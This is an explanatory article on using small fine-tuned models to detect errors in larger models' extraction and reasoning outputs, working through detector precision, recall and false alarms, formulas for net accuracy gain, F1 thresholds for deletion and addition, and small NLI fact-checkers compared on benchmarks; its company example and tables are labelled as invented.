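# Small fine-tuned models as error detectors for larger models: designs, precision and recall, and measured gains

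## What a small error detector does

A small error detector is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on examples of a single task) to find mistakes in a larger model's output. It takes in a source text and the output the larger model produced from it, then scores each part of the output for how likely it is to be wrong. Published detectors range from under a hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to several billion, and the models they check can be a hundred times bigger. The output may be a summary, a database query or a worked mathematics problem. Extraction, where the larger model pulls facts out of a text, is the easiest case to follow because the correct answer depends only on the text.

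### One extraction, two errors

Consider an invented company notice:

> Marlow Instruments, the Leeds-based maker of pressure sensors, has named Dana Okafor chief executive. Okafor succeeds Peter Lind, who retired in June 2025 after eleven years in the post. The company employs 240 people and will open a second plant in Gdańsk next spring.

A large model receives a notice about a firm and has to list the firm's product, headquarters, current and former chief executive, number of employees, founding year and planned sites, leaving out anything the notice does not give. It returns six items. A small detector then takes the notice and the list as input and flags two of the six items.

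| Item | Correct? | Detector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: pressure sensors | yes | no flag | correct pass |
| Headquarters: Leeds | yes | flag | false alarm |
| Chief executive: Dana Okafor | yes | no flag | correct pass |
| Former chief executive: Peter Lind | yes | no flag | correct pass |
| Employees: 240 | yes | no flag | correct pass |
| Founded: 2014 | no | flag | caught error |
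| *Planned site: Gdańsk (not in the list)* | no | no flag | missed error |

The notice gives no founding year; 2014 is when Lind took the job. The founding-year line is therefore a redundant item, meaning one that should not be in the output. The term also covers duplicates and true but unrequested facts, such as Lind's length of service. The Gdańsk plant is a missing item because the notice supports it and the instructions require it, but the list omits it. The detector wrongly flagged "Leeds", which is correct, perhaps because the word "headquarters" never appears in the notice.

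The larger model is the generator and the smaller one is the detector. An item is one unit of the extraction, which here is a field with its value but elsewhere can be an entity, a relation between two entities or a claim. The corrector acts on the detector's flags, and can be the generator on a second attempt, another model, a deletion rule or a person. Names for these roles vary. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among a language model, a critic model and a refine model, and many researchers call the detector a verifier.

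Finding errors and correcting them are separate skills. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor et al., 2023) tested the two separately on step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4, the best of the large models prompted, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of cases. When given the mistake's true location, a large model corrected many of its own wrong answers. Models have improved a great deal since, but the result explains why a component that only finds errors could be useful.

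A wrong value can count as both kinds of error. If the generator had written "Headquarters: London", that one error would count twice, as a redundant London and a missing Leeds, unless the scorer has a separate class for wrong values. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 PDF documents with human-made answer keys, has such a class. It also records an omission when the key has a value and the output lacks the field, and a hallucination when the key marks a field as empty and the output fills it. The difference between omissions and hallucinations matters in practice because a hallucination passes false information to the next system, while an omission loses true information.

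Benchmarks of this sort also show that a detector has to find errors in output that parses and looks normal. In one of the benchmark's domains, 90% of outputs were valid, but the pass rate for their contents was 12.5%. In another, six leading models of early 2026 failed to produce any valid output for a financial schema of 369 fields, but an ordinary parser catches that failure.

Models commonly both omit items and add wrong ones, though the mix seems to depend on the model. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (2024) sorted GPT-4's errors by hand. In most sub-tasks, more than 60% of the errors were text spans that GPT-4 either left out or added beyond the answer key. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on papers about microbes and cancer, and found that omissions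 were far more frequent. Across 75 question instances, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made 68 omissions and no hallucinations or distortions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash omitted less and hallucinated a little.

That comparison also shows that answer keys can be incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 51 pieces of information that the experts had not given, and the papers supported all 51. A mechanical comparison with the experts' answers would have scored every one as redundant. If a detector is trained or tested against an incomplete key, pointing out a real gap can count as a false alarm, and flagging a good item can count as a correct detection.

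### Two precisions and two recalls

Precision and recall each have two meanings in this subject, and readers often confuse them. The extractor's precision is the share of its listed items that are correct, and redundant items lower it. Its recall is the share of the required items that it listed. In the Marlow example, both are five out of six.

The detector's precision and recall are about flags. They come from the four outcomes in the table above:

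- detector precision = caught errors ÷ (caught errors + false alarms)
- detector recall = caught errors ÷ (caught errors + missed errors)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes)

The Marlow detector raised two flags and one was right, so its precision is one half. It caught one of the two real errors, so its recall is also one half. Its other flag was on one of the five correct items, so its false-alarm rate is 20%.

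A small model's precision and recall are easy to confuse with those of the large model it helps. In *Improving Recall of Large Language Models* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model extracted relations from sentences containing more than seven of them. Of the relations it listed, 78% were correct (precision), but it found only 46% of those it should have listed (recall). To improve recall, the study added a small model that scores pairs of entities and passes the likely ones to the large model as hints. Wrong hints can mislead the large model, so the small model needs high precision to raise the large model's recall.

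The three detector measures are standard for any yes-or-no classifier. Google defines them the same way in its machine-learning course, but calls the false-alarm rate the false positive rate. It also warns against relying on accuracy when one class is rare. If 1% of items are wrong, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate but catches no errors.

Computing the false-alarm rate requires counting the correct things that the detector did not flag. In extraction, this is easy for listed items. For missing items, it is possible only when a schema fixes the slots in advance, because nobody can count all the facts that a text does not contain.

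All three numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more missed errors. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. F1 on faulty outputs can hide how often a detector flags correct ones. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector of 0.6 billion parameters to mark the wrong tokens (words or pieces of words) in mathematical solutions. On faulty solutions to the Math-500 problem set, it scored an F1 of 64, against 55 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model some fifty times its size. On correct solutions, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the text, while QwQ-32B flagged about 0.2%. If the generator is nearly always right, the larger model's lower rate of false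 alarms could be worth more than the smaller one's better F1. The net gain or loss depends on these quantities and on how often the generator errs.

### What happens after a flag

A flag changes nothing until a corrector acts on it. Deletion is the simplest response, but it can only help with redundant items. If a rule deletes both flagged lines in the Marlow list, the four that remain are all correct, so the extractor's precision rises from five sixths to one. Its recall drops from five sixths to four sixths, because the rule also deletes the Leeds entry, which was correct but flagged by mistake.

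Asking the generator again may produce a better answer, and it suits missing items, which a deletion rule cannot supply. The second request can include the detector's findings. Ding and colleagues tell the large model which pairs of entities may be related and let it decide the relation. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a second model grades each extracted field between 0 and 1, and a retry that includes the earlier values gives better results than the first pass. However, a retry can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

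A third option is to send the flagged item to a person. *Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fills database tables from documents and uses lightweight classifiers to flag doubtful values, which then go to a committee of stronger models or to human reviewers. The share of wrong rows fell from as much as 30% to below 1%. The detector and the correctors produced that drop together, so it is a poor guide to what the classifiers would achieve with a weaker corrector. Each false alarm makes a reviewer check a value that was already right, so the researchers treat a low number of false alarms as a design requirement.

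The system can also withhold the output, leaving the field blank or declining to answer. *PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) does this for camera data such as lens and aperture. Its detector, the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT, scores six fields separately. For each field, the system keeps the main generator's value, replaces it with another generator's value, or returns a blank when no candidate scores high enough. It left 8.7% of fields blank, and 91% of those blanks avoided an error. Extraction F1 rose from 0.745, for the best single generator after its formatting was cleaned up, to 0.890. Using the true labels to choose among the candidates would have given 0.896. The rise from 0.745 somewhat overstates what a detector could add to a single generator, because this one had six generators' answers to choose from.

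Kotte also tried the detector without the source text, which nearly eliminated the gain. F1 reached only 0.695, against 0.685 for the best generator's raw output. A detector given only the output can learn what a plausible lens name looks like, but it cannot check whether the user mentioned that lens.

### Why a separate small model

Tyen and colleagues give several reasons to train a small classifier on labelled examples of a generator's mistakes instead of fine-tuning the generator on them. The classifier needs far less computing power and data. It works with any generator, including models that customers can reach only through an API, which gives no access to the model's weights. A team can adopt a new generator and keep its detector, or retrain the detector without changing the generator. Unlike an update to the generator's weights, the detector's flags also show where an error is, which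 helps people debug the system.

Teams often choose a separate detector mainly because they can't access the larger model's parameters. Pan and colleagues call fine-tuning giant closed models infeasible and point out that correcting output after generation doesn't require that access. Some detectors do need access to the generator's internals. The classifiers of Chao and colleagues take the generator's hidden states (the internal activations it computes while writing) as input, so they work only where the team runs the generator itself.

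Candussio (2026) argues in a master's thesis, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, that training a dedicated verifier takes computing resources many users lack and ties the system to particular fields of knowledge. The computing objection looks weak for small detectors, since Kotte trained DistilBERT in about two hours on one graphics processor. But that run used nearly 249,000 labelled examples, so obtaining labels could still be a barrier.

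Candussio's second criticism is stronger. Kotte's detector worked well on new generators. When trained on the outputs of four models and tested on six, it still reached an F1 of 0.874 or 0.884, depending on which two models were left out of training. But all the measurements come from camera data, and Kotte expects that a new subject may require new thresholds. This type of detector seems to transfer more easily to new generators than to new subjects.

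A weaker model may also fail to recognise a stronger model's mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that errors by stronger generators are harder for verifiers to detect, although their verifiers were prompted general models that hadn't been fine-tuned for the job. Still, checking an answer may be easier than producing one. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, a grading model received the same document as the extractor plus the extractor's values, and its corrected values matched the truth 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the extractor. This supports the idea that checking is easier, but the grader was itself a large language model, so the result doesn't show how small a checker can be.

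Trained verifiers go back to OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school math problem and used a second model to pick the most promising one. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. The verifier ranked whole solutions and did not flag individual errors. It remained effective when it was much smaller than the generator, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it often relied on fairly coarse heuristics.

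## How detector precision and recall limit the gain

The improvement a detector brings depends on five rates, and only two of them describe the detector:

- e, the error rate: the share of items the generator got wrong before any checking
- r, the detector's recall
- f, the detector's false-alarm rate
- c, the repair rate: the chance that the corrector fixes a flagged item that really was wrong
- d, the break rate: the chance that the corrector spoils a flagged item that was right

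The simplest case is a schema with a fixed set of slots. Accuracy is the share of slots that are right, and a blank that should hold a value counts as wrong.

### From flags to a net gain

The generator gets a share e of the items wrong. The detector flags a fraction r of those, and the corrector fixes a fraction c of the flagged ones, so a share erc of all items turns from wrong to right. The other 1 − e of the items were right to begin with. The detector flags a fraction f of them by mistake and the corrector spoils a fraction d of those, so a share (1 − e)fd turns from right to wrong. Items without a flag stay as they were. Therefore:

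change in accuracy = erc − (1 − e)fd

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity for a system that checks chemical claims against databases. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses it for models that revise their own answers when their confidence is low.

An oracle detector, which researchers simulate with the true labels, catches every error (r = 1) and raises no false alarms (f = 0). Its gain, ec, is the most any detector can achieve with the same corrector. If the generator is wrong on 10% of items and the corrector fixes half of the errors it receives, the maximum gain is five percentage points. A detector that raises no false alarms achieves a fraction r of the maximum.

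Polat and colleagues found that recall accounted for most of the variation in their gains. Recall ranged from 19% to 94% across claim types, while the repair rate stayed between 80% and 97% because the system gave the generator the correct value from the database. For molecular formulas, an error rate of 22%, a recall of 82% and a repair rate of 97% imply that 4.5% stay wrong, ignoring false alarms, which is close to the observed figure of about 4%. The rates came from the same runs as the result, so the match confirms that the figures are consistent but doesn't show that the calculation can predict the result in a new case.

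### The break-even precision

Flags on real errors make up a share er of all items and false alarms a share (1 − e)f, so:

detector precision = er / (er + (1 − e)f)

Call it p. Each flag is worth c with probability p and costs d with probability 1 − p, so the average flag changes the number of right items by pc − (1 − p)d. That is positive only if

p > d / (c + d)

If the corrector spoils right items as often as it fixes wrong ones, more than half of the detector's flags must be correct for accuracy to improve. A corrector that fixes 80% of real errors and spoils 5% of right items needs a detector precision of about 6%, while one that fixes 20% and spoils 40% needs about 67%. A careful human reviewer may spoil almost no right items, so almost any precision improves accuracy.

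The rule also applies to retrying every item without a detector. This is the same as flagging every item, so the precision of the flags equals the generator's error rate. When c = d, retrying every item helps only if the generator is wrong more than half the time.

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of one detector (r = 0.8, f = 0.1) and one corrector (c = d = 0.5) on 1,000 items from generators of different quality. The counts are averages, so some include halves.

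| Error rate | True flags | False flags | Detector precision | Repaired | Broken | Net change | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% | 120 | 35 | +85 | +150 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 80 | 40 | +40 | +100 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 40 | 45 | −5 | +50 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 20 | 47.5 | −27.5 | +25 |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 8 | 49 | −41 | +10 |

The same detector raises the weakest generator's accuracy from 70% to 78.5% but lowers another's from 90% to 89.5%. The gain is zero when the generator's error rate e equals fd / (rc + fd), which is 11% here, and negative when e is lower.

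At low error rates, false alarms matter more than missed errors. In the 10% row, perfect recall with the same false-alarm rate would turn the loss of 5 items into a gain of 5. Halving the false-alarm rate with the same recall would turn the loss into a gain of 17.5. Halving the break rate would have the same effect, because f and d appear only as a product.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, combines detection and correction into two rates: the share of wrong answers that end up right (rc) and the share of right answers that end up wrong (fd). To break even at an error rate of e, the first must be at least (1 − e)/e times the second. That multiplier is 3 at an error rate of 25% and 19 at 5%. At 5%, even fixing every wrong answer can't make up for spoiling more than one right answer in 19. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect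 that is especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Tyen and colleagues had noticed the effect in 2023, when they calculated that one correction procedure would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

When a generator makes no errors, checking its answers can only lower its accuracy. In the tests by Polat and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stated all 35 physical constants correctly before checking, but only 33 (94%) afterwards.

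Before-and-after scores are rarely enough to calculate the two rates. In a published result that Reitich discusses, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 grade-school maths problems correctly, then revised its answers and had 183 right. It may have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken 17. To use the formula, researchers have to record whether each answer was right before and after revision.

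### Why flags become less reliable as the generator improves

The table's precision column falls from 77% to 14% although nothing about the detector changes. The odds form of the precision formula explains why:

true flags ÷ false flags = e/(1 − e) × r/f

The second factor depends on the detector and is 8 in the illustration. The first depends on the generator and shrinks as the generator improves. Tests for rare diseases have the same problem. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide for developers of diagnostic tests, gives the example of a test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. Its positive results are right 82% of the time when half the population has the disease, but only 19% of the time when 5% has it.

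*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, found that only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are right when 2% of the entries in a bibliography are bad. By the odds formula, its recall must be only about twice its false-alarm rate. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad entries, but fewer than 3% of their flags were right. Even the best tool raised four or five false alarms for each real catch at error rates of 1–2%. The tools' precision varies with the error rate, but the benchmark's ranking of them doesn't, because it depends on r/f.

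Precision is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate of the test set. Developers often test on equal numbers of right and wrong items, where the detector in the illustration would have a precision of 89%. Its precision falls to 47% when the generator errs on one item in ten.

The odds form also turns the break-even rule into a requirement on the detector alone:

r/f > (1 − e)/e × d/c

With c = d, the ratio has to exceed 2.3 at an error rate of 30%, 9 at 10% and 49 at 2%. High recall doesn't help if it comes with a matching number of false alarms. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged a value when repeated samples from the generator disagreed. Recall on formation energies (a property of materials) rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate stayed flat or rose slightly. With one generator, the second detector also flagged 94% of the correct values.

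A good ratio may still not be enough if the corrector is poor. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the generator was right 74% of the time, and the corrector fixed 28% of the wrong answers it received but spoiled 96% of the right ones. The detector was respectable, scoring the wrong answer higher than the right one in 80% of random pairs, but the best gain at any threshold was about a quarter of a percentage point.

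### Lists scored by F1

Most extraction tasks produce a list whose length isn't fixed, and researchers usually score it by F1. Suppose the text requires T items and the generator lists n, of which k are right. The list's precision is k/n and its recall is k/T, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F = 2k / (n + T)

Deleting a redundant item lowers n, and adding a missing item raises both k and n. A detector that proposes either change will sometimes be wrong, so we need to determine how sure it has to be.

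**Deletion.** Let w be the chance that a listed item is wrong. Deleting it shortens the list by one and loses a right item with probability 1 − w, so expected F1 becomes 2(k − (1 − w)) / (n + T − 1). This is higher than F if 2k − 2(1 − w) > F(n + T) − F. Since 2k equals F(n + T), those terms cancel and leave 2(1 − w) < F, which means

w > 1 − F/2

**Addition.** Let q be the chance that a proposed item is right. Adding it makes expected F1 equal to 2(k + q) / (n + T + 1). This is higher than F if 2k + 2q > F(n + T) + F, and the same cancellation leaves

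q > F/2

Both results follow from the rule that an item belongs in the list if its chance of being right exceeds half the F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved the general version in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showing that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

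F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold for including an item is never above a 50% chance of being right, and deleting an item always requires at least a 50% chance that it is wrong. The inclusion threshold also falls as the extractor gets worse. At an F1 of 40%, a proposed item with a 25% chance of being right is worth adding, and a listed item is worth deleting only if it is more than 80% likely to be wrong. These thresholds are specific to F1 and may not suit a user for whom a false entry does more damage than a missing one.

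Lipton and colleagues also showed that a classifier with no information maximises expected F1 by including everything. Deleting listed items at random likewise lowers F1 on average, however many errors the list contains, because the share of listed items that are right, k/n, is always above F/2, which is k/(n + T).

The deletion rule also applies to a batch of flags, with detector precision in place of w. The Marlow list had an F1 of 83.3%, so deleting the flagged items would raise F1 only if detector precision were above 58%. The detector's precision was 50%, and deleting both flagged items lowers F1 to 80%.

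A larger invented example shows the ceilings. A document set requires 100 items, and the generator returns 90, of which 80 are right. Ten of the returned items are redundant, and 20 required items are missing. F1 is 160/190, or 84.2%.

| Action | Right | Listed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 | 84.2% |
| Delete all 10 redundant items, nothing else | 80 | 80 | 88.9% |
| Add all 20 missing items, nothing else | 100 | 110 | 95.2% |
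| Delete with 70% recall, 5% false alarms | 76 | 79 | 84.9% |
| Delete with 70% recall, 10% false alarms | 72 | 75 | 82.3% |
| Add 20 proposals, 10 of them right | 90 | 110 | 85.7% |
| Add 20 proposals, 8 of them right | 88 | 110 | 83.8% |

A perfect deletion detector adds 4.7 points of F1. A realistic one, with 70% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, adds only 0.7, because it removes four right items along with seven redundant ones. Its precision is 64%, just above the 58% needed to break even. If the false-alarm rate rises to 10%, the detector deletes eight right items, precision drops to 47%, and F1 falls by almost two points. The break-even false-alarm rate at this recall is about 6.4%, which is demanding for a detector that can only delete. The limit is this low because the list starts with eight right items for every redundant one.

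Perfect addition would raise F1 by 11 points, more than perfect deletion would, partly because this generator omits twice as much as it invents. Each correct addition also raises F1 by more, about 0.6 points at this starting point, compared with about 0.45 for each correct deletion. Deleting a right item lowers F1 by about 0.6 points, and adding a wrong one lowers it by about 0.45. A missing-item detector therefore needs 42% of its proposals to be right to break even, whereas the deletion detector needs 58% of its flags to be right.

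If the corrector replaces one value with another, the list stays the same length, so n + T doesn't change. F1 then rises exactly when the corrector fixes more items than it breaks, and the precision threshold is again d/(c + d).

### Accuracy after withholding or regenerating

A system can also hold back whatever the detector flags, as Kotte's does when it leaves a camera field blank. Two groups get through: right outputs without a flag, a share (1 − e)(1 − f) of the total, and wrong outputs that the detector missed, a share e(1 − r). The accuracy of the accepted outputs is

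(1 − e)(1 − f) / ((1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − r))

The detector from the earlier illustration does well under this rule. At an error rate of 30%, it lets 69% of outputs through, and 91.3% of those are right. At 10%, it lets 83% through, and 97.6% of those are right. The second generator lost accuracy when a corrector acted on the flags. Withholding has no break rate because it doesn't change any outputs, but it does reduce coverage. For the second generator, the system blocks 170 of every 1,000 outputs, including 90 that were right.

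In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) writes the formula in terms of odds. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1 − f)/(1 − r), regardless of which model generated it. For this detector the factor is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so odds of 9 to 1 become 40.5 to 1, which is the 97.6% above. Accepted outputs are more accurate than the original ones whenever recall exceeds the false-alarm rate. This condition is far easier to meet than the break-even rule for correction.

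Regenerating flagged outputs can restore the lost coverage. If the generator retries until an output passes, and the attempts are independent, the final accuracy is still 97.6%, with no blanks. Aksu's formula for the expected number of attempts, one divided by the acceptance rate, gives 1.2 per item at an error rate of 10% and 1.45 at 30%. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between this final accuracy and the generator's own accuracy "verifier gain". They tested it on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, and it predicted the measured improvement well, better at ten attempts than at three. They use "precision" to mean the accuracy of accepted outputs, not the share of flags that are right.

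Even one independent retry would raise accuracy in the case where correction lowered it. A fresh draw is right with probability 1 − e, so c = 1 − e and d = e, and the gain simplifies to e(1 − e)(r − f). At an error rate of 10%, the gain is 6.3 points, compared with a loss of half a point when c = d = 0.5. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the second attempt is independent of the first.

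### What the formulas assume

The gain formula is exact for the items on which the five rates were measured, but applying those rates to other items can introduce errors.

A change in the mix of items can bias the forecast in either direction. Reitich estimated average repair and break rates on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, the average prediction error was 0.8 percentage points. The error rose to 7.1 points when all the problems came from one level, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. In extraction, document type probably has a similar effect to difficulty level, so a rate measured on short invoices may be of little use for predicting results on long contracts.

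Replacing the generator with a better one usually makes the forecast too optimistic. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on medical statistics, notes that a test's recall and false-alarm rate are independent of how common a disease is only if nothing except the disease affects the result. Errors differ in how easy they are to spot, and a stronger generator tends to eliminate the easy ones first. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators' mistakes are harder to detect, which suggests that r falls along with e. The repair rate may fall too, since the errors that remain are often the ones the generator can't fix. If so, the table above, which holds r and c constant, overstates the gain from the detector in its lower rows.

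The formula also needs repair and break rates for flagged items, which can differ from the rates for all items. Using the repair rate for all items understates the gain if errors that are easy to detect are also easy to repair. If false alarms cluster on ambiguous items, where the corrector is also likely to go wrong, the break rate for all items is too low and the forecast overstates the gain. Both rates can change with the threshold, so Chen and colleagues treat them as functions of it.

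Measured repair rates may also be too high because they count formatting fixes. Chen and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement from self-revision came from answers that a program could parse only after revision. Such fixes raise the score, but a better parser would do the same without a detector.

The independence assumption matters most for regeneration. In an extreme hypothetical case, the generator always fails on 30% of items and always succeeds on the rest. The formula predicts 91.3% accuracy with regeneration, but new attempts only repeat the old answers. If the detector's verdict varies between attempts, every answer eventually passes and accuracy returns to 70%. If the verdict is stable, flagged items never pass, and retrying does no better than withholding them. Real generators fall between this case and full independence. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026)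 reports that Llama-3-8B solves competition maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems. Assuming independent attempts therefore overstates the benefit of regeneration, sometimes by a lot.

The same bias affects systems that stack several detectors. Two independent copies of the detector above would multiply the odds by about 20 (4.5 × 4.5). In Iyengar's data, however, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so a second detector often repeats the first one's mistake. A detector can also make the same mistakes as the generator. Lu and colleagues found that verifier gain shrank as the two models' answers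 became more alike, and was smallest when a model checked its own work. Recall measured on one generator's errors is therefore likely to overstate recall for a generator that resembles the detector more closely.

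## Detecting redundant and unsupported items

A redundant item is easier to detect than a missing one because the detector has an item to compare with the source. Without the source, a detector may have to look for disagreement between repeated answers, which is a weaker test. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that for 39% to 99% of the questions a model got wrong, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers meant the same thing. A generator that gives 2014 as Marlow's founding year on every attempt would pass a consistency test, even though the notice doesn't support the date.

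Comparing items with the source catches only unsupported ones. A duplicate matches the source as well as the original does, so a detector has to compare items with each other to find it. True but unrequested facts, such as Lind's eleven years in the post, also pass the source comparison, and a detector can rule them out only by checking the instructions or the schema.

### Scoring an item against its source

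The usual design has four steps:

1. A template turns the item into a sentence. "Founded: 2014" becomes "Marlow Instruments was founded in 2014."
2. The system pairs the sentence with the source, or with passages from it if the source is long.
3. A small classifier reads the pair and estimates the probability that the passage supports the sentence.
4. The system flags the item if that probability is below a threshold.

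The classifier performs natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text entails another (anyone who accepts the first should accept the second), contradicts it, or does neither. The notice neither gives nor rules out a founding year of 2014, so that pair is neutral. Many fact-checking models merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "unsupported" class, which suits extraction because neither kind of item belongs in the output.

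The template's wording can affect the result. For example, "Marlow's headquarters are in Leeds" might score low against "the Leeds-based maker of pressure sensors", while "Marlow is based in Leeds" would probably pass.

Long sources need an extra step. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 passages of different lengths. DeBERTa-v3-Large, an NLI model with 435 million parameters, compares each claim with every passage, and the claim's score is

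score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

The two maxima can come from different passages. A score near zero usually means no passage addresses the claim, while a clearly negative score means some passage contradicts it, so the score can help separate inventions from misreadings. Each comparison takes a single pass through a model that needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory.

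### Small fact-checkers beside larger models

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) showed that a small model could check whether a document supports a claim nearly as well as the best large models of its time. It introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pairs mostly model-written claims with documents and human judgements of whether each document supports its claim. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims kept, or (r + 1 − f)/2 in the notation used earlier. Guessing scores 50%. A MiniCheck model with 770 million parameters scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

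The benchmark has since grown from ten datasets to eleven, and several small checkers now outscore the large models of 2024. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model that also writes a justification citing the document. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained to write a short rationale before its verdict. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leading systems as of November 2026, including the Nimble models from Bespoke Labs.

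| Model | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% | Rao and colleagues |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 75.7% | Bergeron and colleagues |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% | Bergeron and colleagues |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 76.5% | Bergeron and colleagues |
| Nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| Nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% | Hobbs and Hinson |
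| *GPT-4o, prompted* | undisclosed | 75.9% | Bergeron and colleagues |
| *Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted* | undisclosed | 77.2% | Bergeron and colleagues |

Differences of about one point mean little here, because the 95% confidence interval Hobbs and Hinson calculated for their own system was about two points wide. ThinknCheck's score also needs a caveat, because Rao and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's development split, which comes from the same datasets as the test split. The original MiniCheck was trained on synthetic errors and general NLI data instead.

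Rao and colleagues consider the written rationale essential because the same model trained without it scored only 57.5%. However, the original MiniCheck, a smaller model that wrote no rationale, scored 74.7% on ten of the eleven datasets. A small checker can evidently do without a rationale if its training data suit the task.

Specialised models are still far cheaper than frontier models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial classifier of undisclosed size, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a statistical tie, but checking 1,000 claims cost about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra did almost no reasoning in this test, but a higher effort setting raised its score by only 0.3 points.

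Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra passed 14%, so Do Rosario and Atef call Jev more permissive. Their published figures imply that Jev wrongly rejected 54 of the 297 supported claims and GPT-6 Astra rejected 79. The ratio of recall to false-alarm rate is therefore about 4.2 for Jev and 3.2 for GPT-6 Astra. If 10% of claims were unsupported, about 32% of Jev's flags would be correct, compared with 26% of GPT-6 Astra's.

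High balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee high precision. RAGTruth, the largest dataset in the benchmark, has 16,371 claims, of which 7.8% are unsupported. One of the low-cost commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested caught 79% of the unsupported claims and kept 93% of the supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86%. That works out to about 1,000 correct flags and 1,100 false alarms, a precision of 48%. Deleting flagged items would need a precision of 55% to improve a list with an F1 of 90%.

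### Marking the wrong words

An entailment checker gives one verdict for the whole item, which Tang and colleagues list as a limitation of MiniCheck. A span tagger labels individual tokens of the output as right or wrong, as the mathematics detector of Min and colleagues does. Suppose the generator had written "Former chief executive: Peter Lind, who retired in June 2024". An entailment checker would flag the whole entry, but a tagger could mark just "2024", the only part that needs to change. The difference hardly matters for a field as short as "Employees: 240", but tagging is more useful for summaries and long text fields.

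A tagger needs to learn which words are wrong, while an entailment checker needs only one label per claim. RAGTruth includes word-level labels, but these take more work to produce, and some developers use synthetic errors instead. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes one such tagger, RIPA. A written justification like HalluGuard's may also help locate an error without word-level labels, but the system then has to interpret free text.

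### Splitting an output into claims

Another way to locate an error is to have a language model split the output into single claims, which the detector then checks separately. Most extracted fields are already single claims, but a summary, an event description or a relation with several attributes may combine a wrong detail with several right ones.

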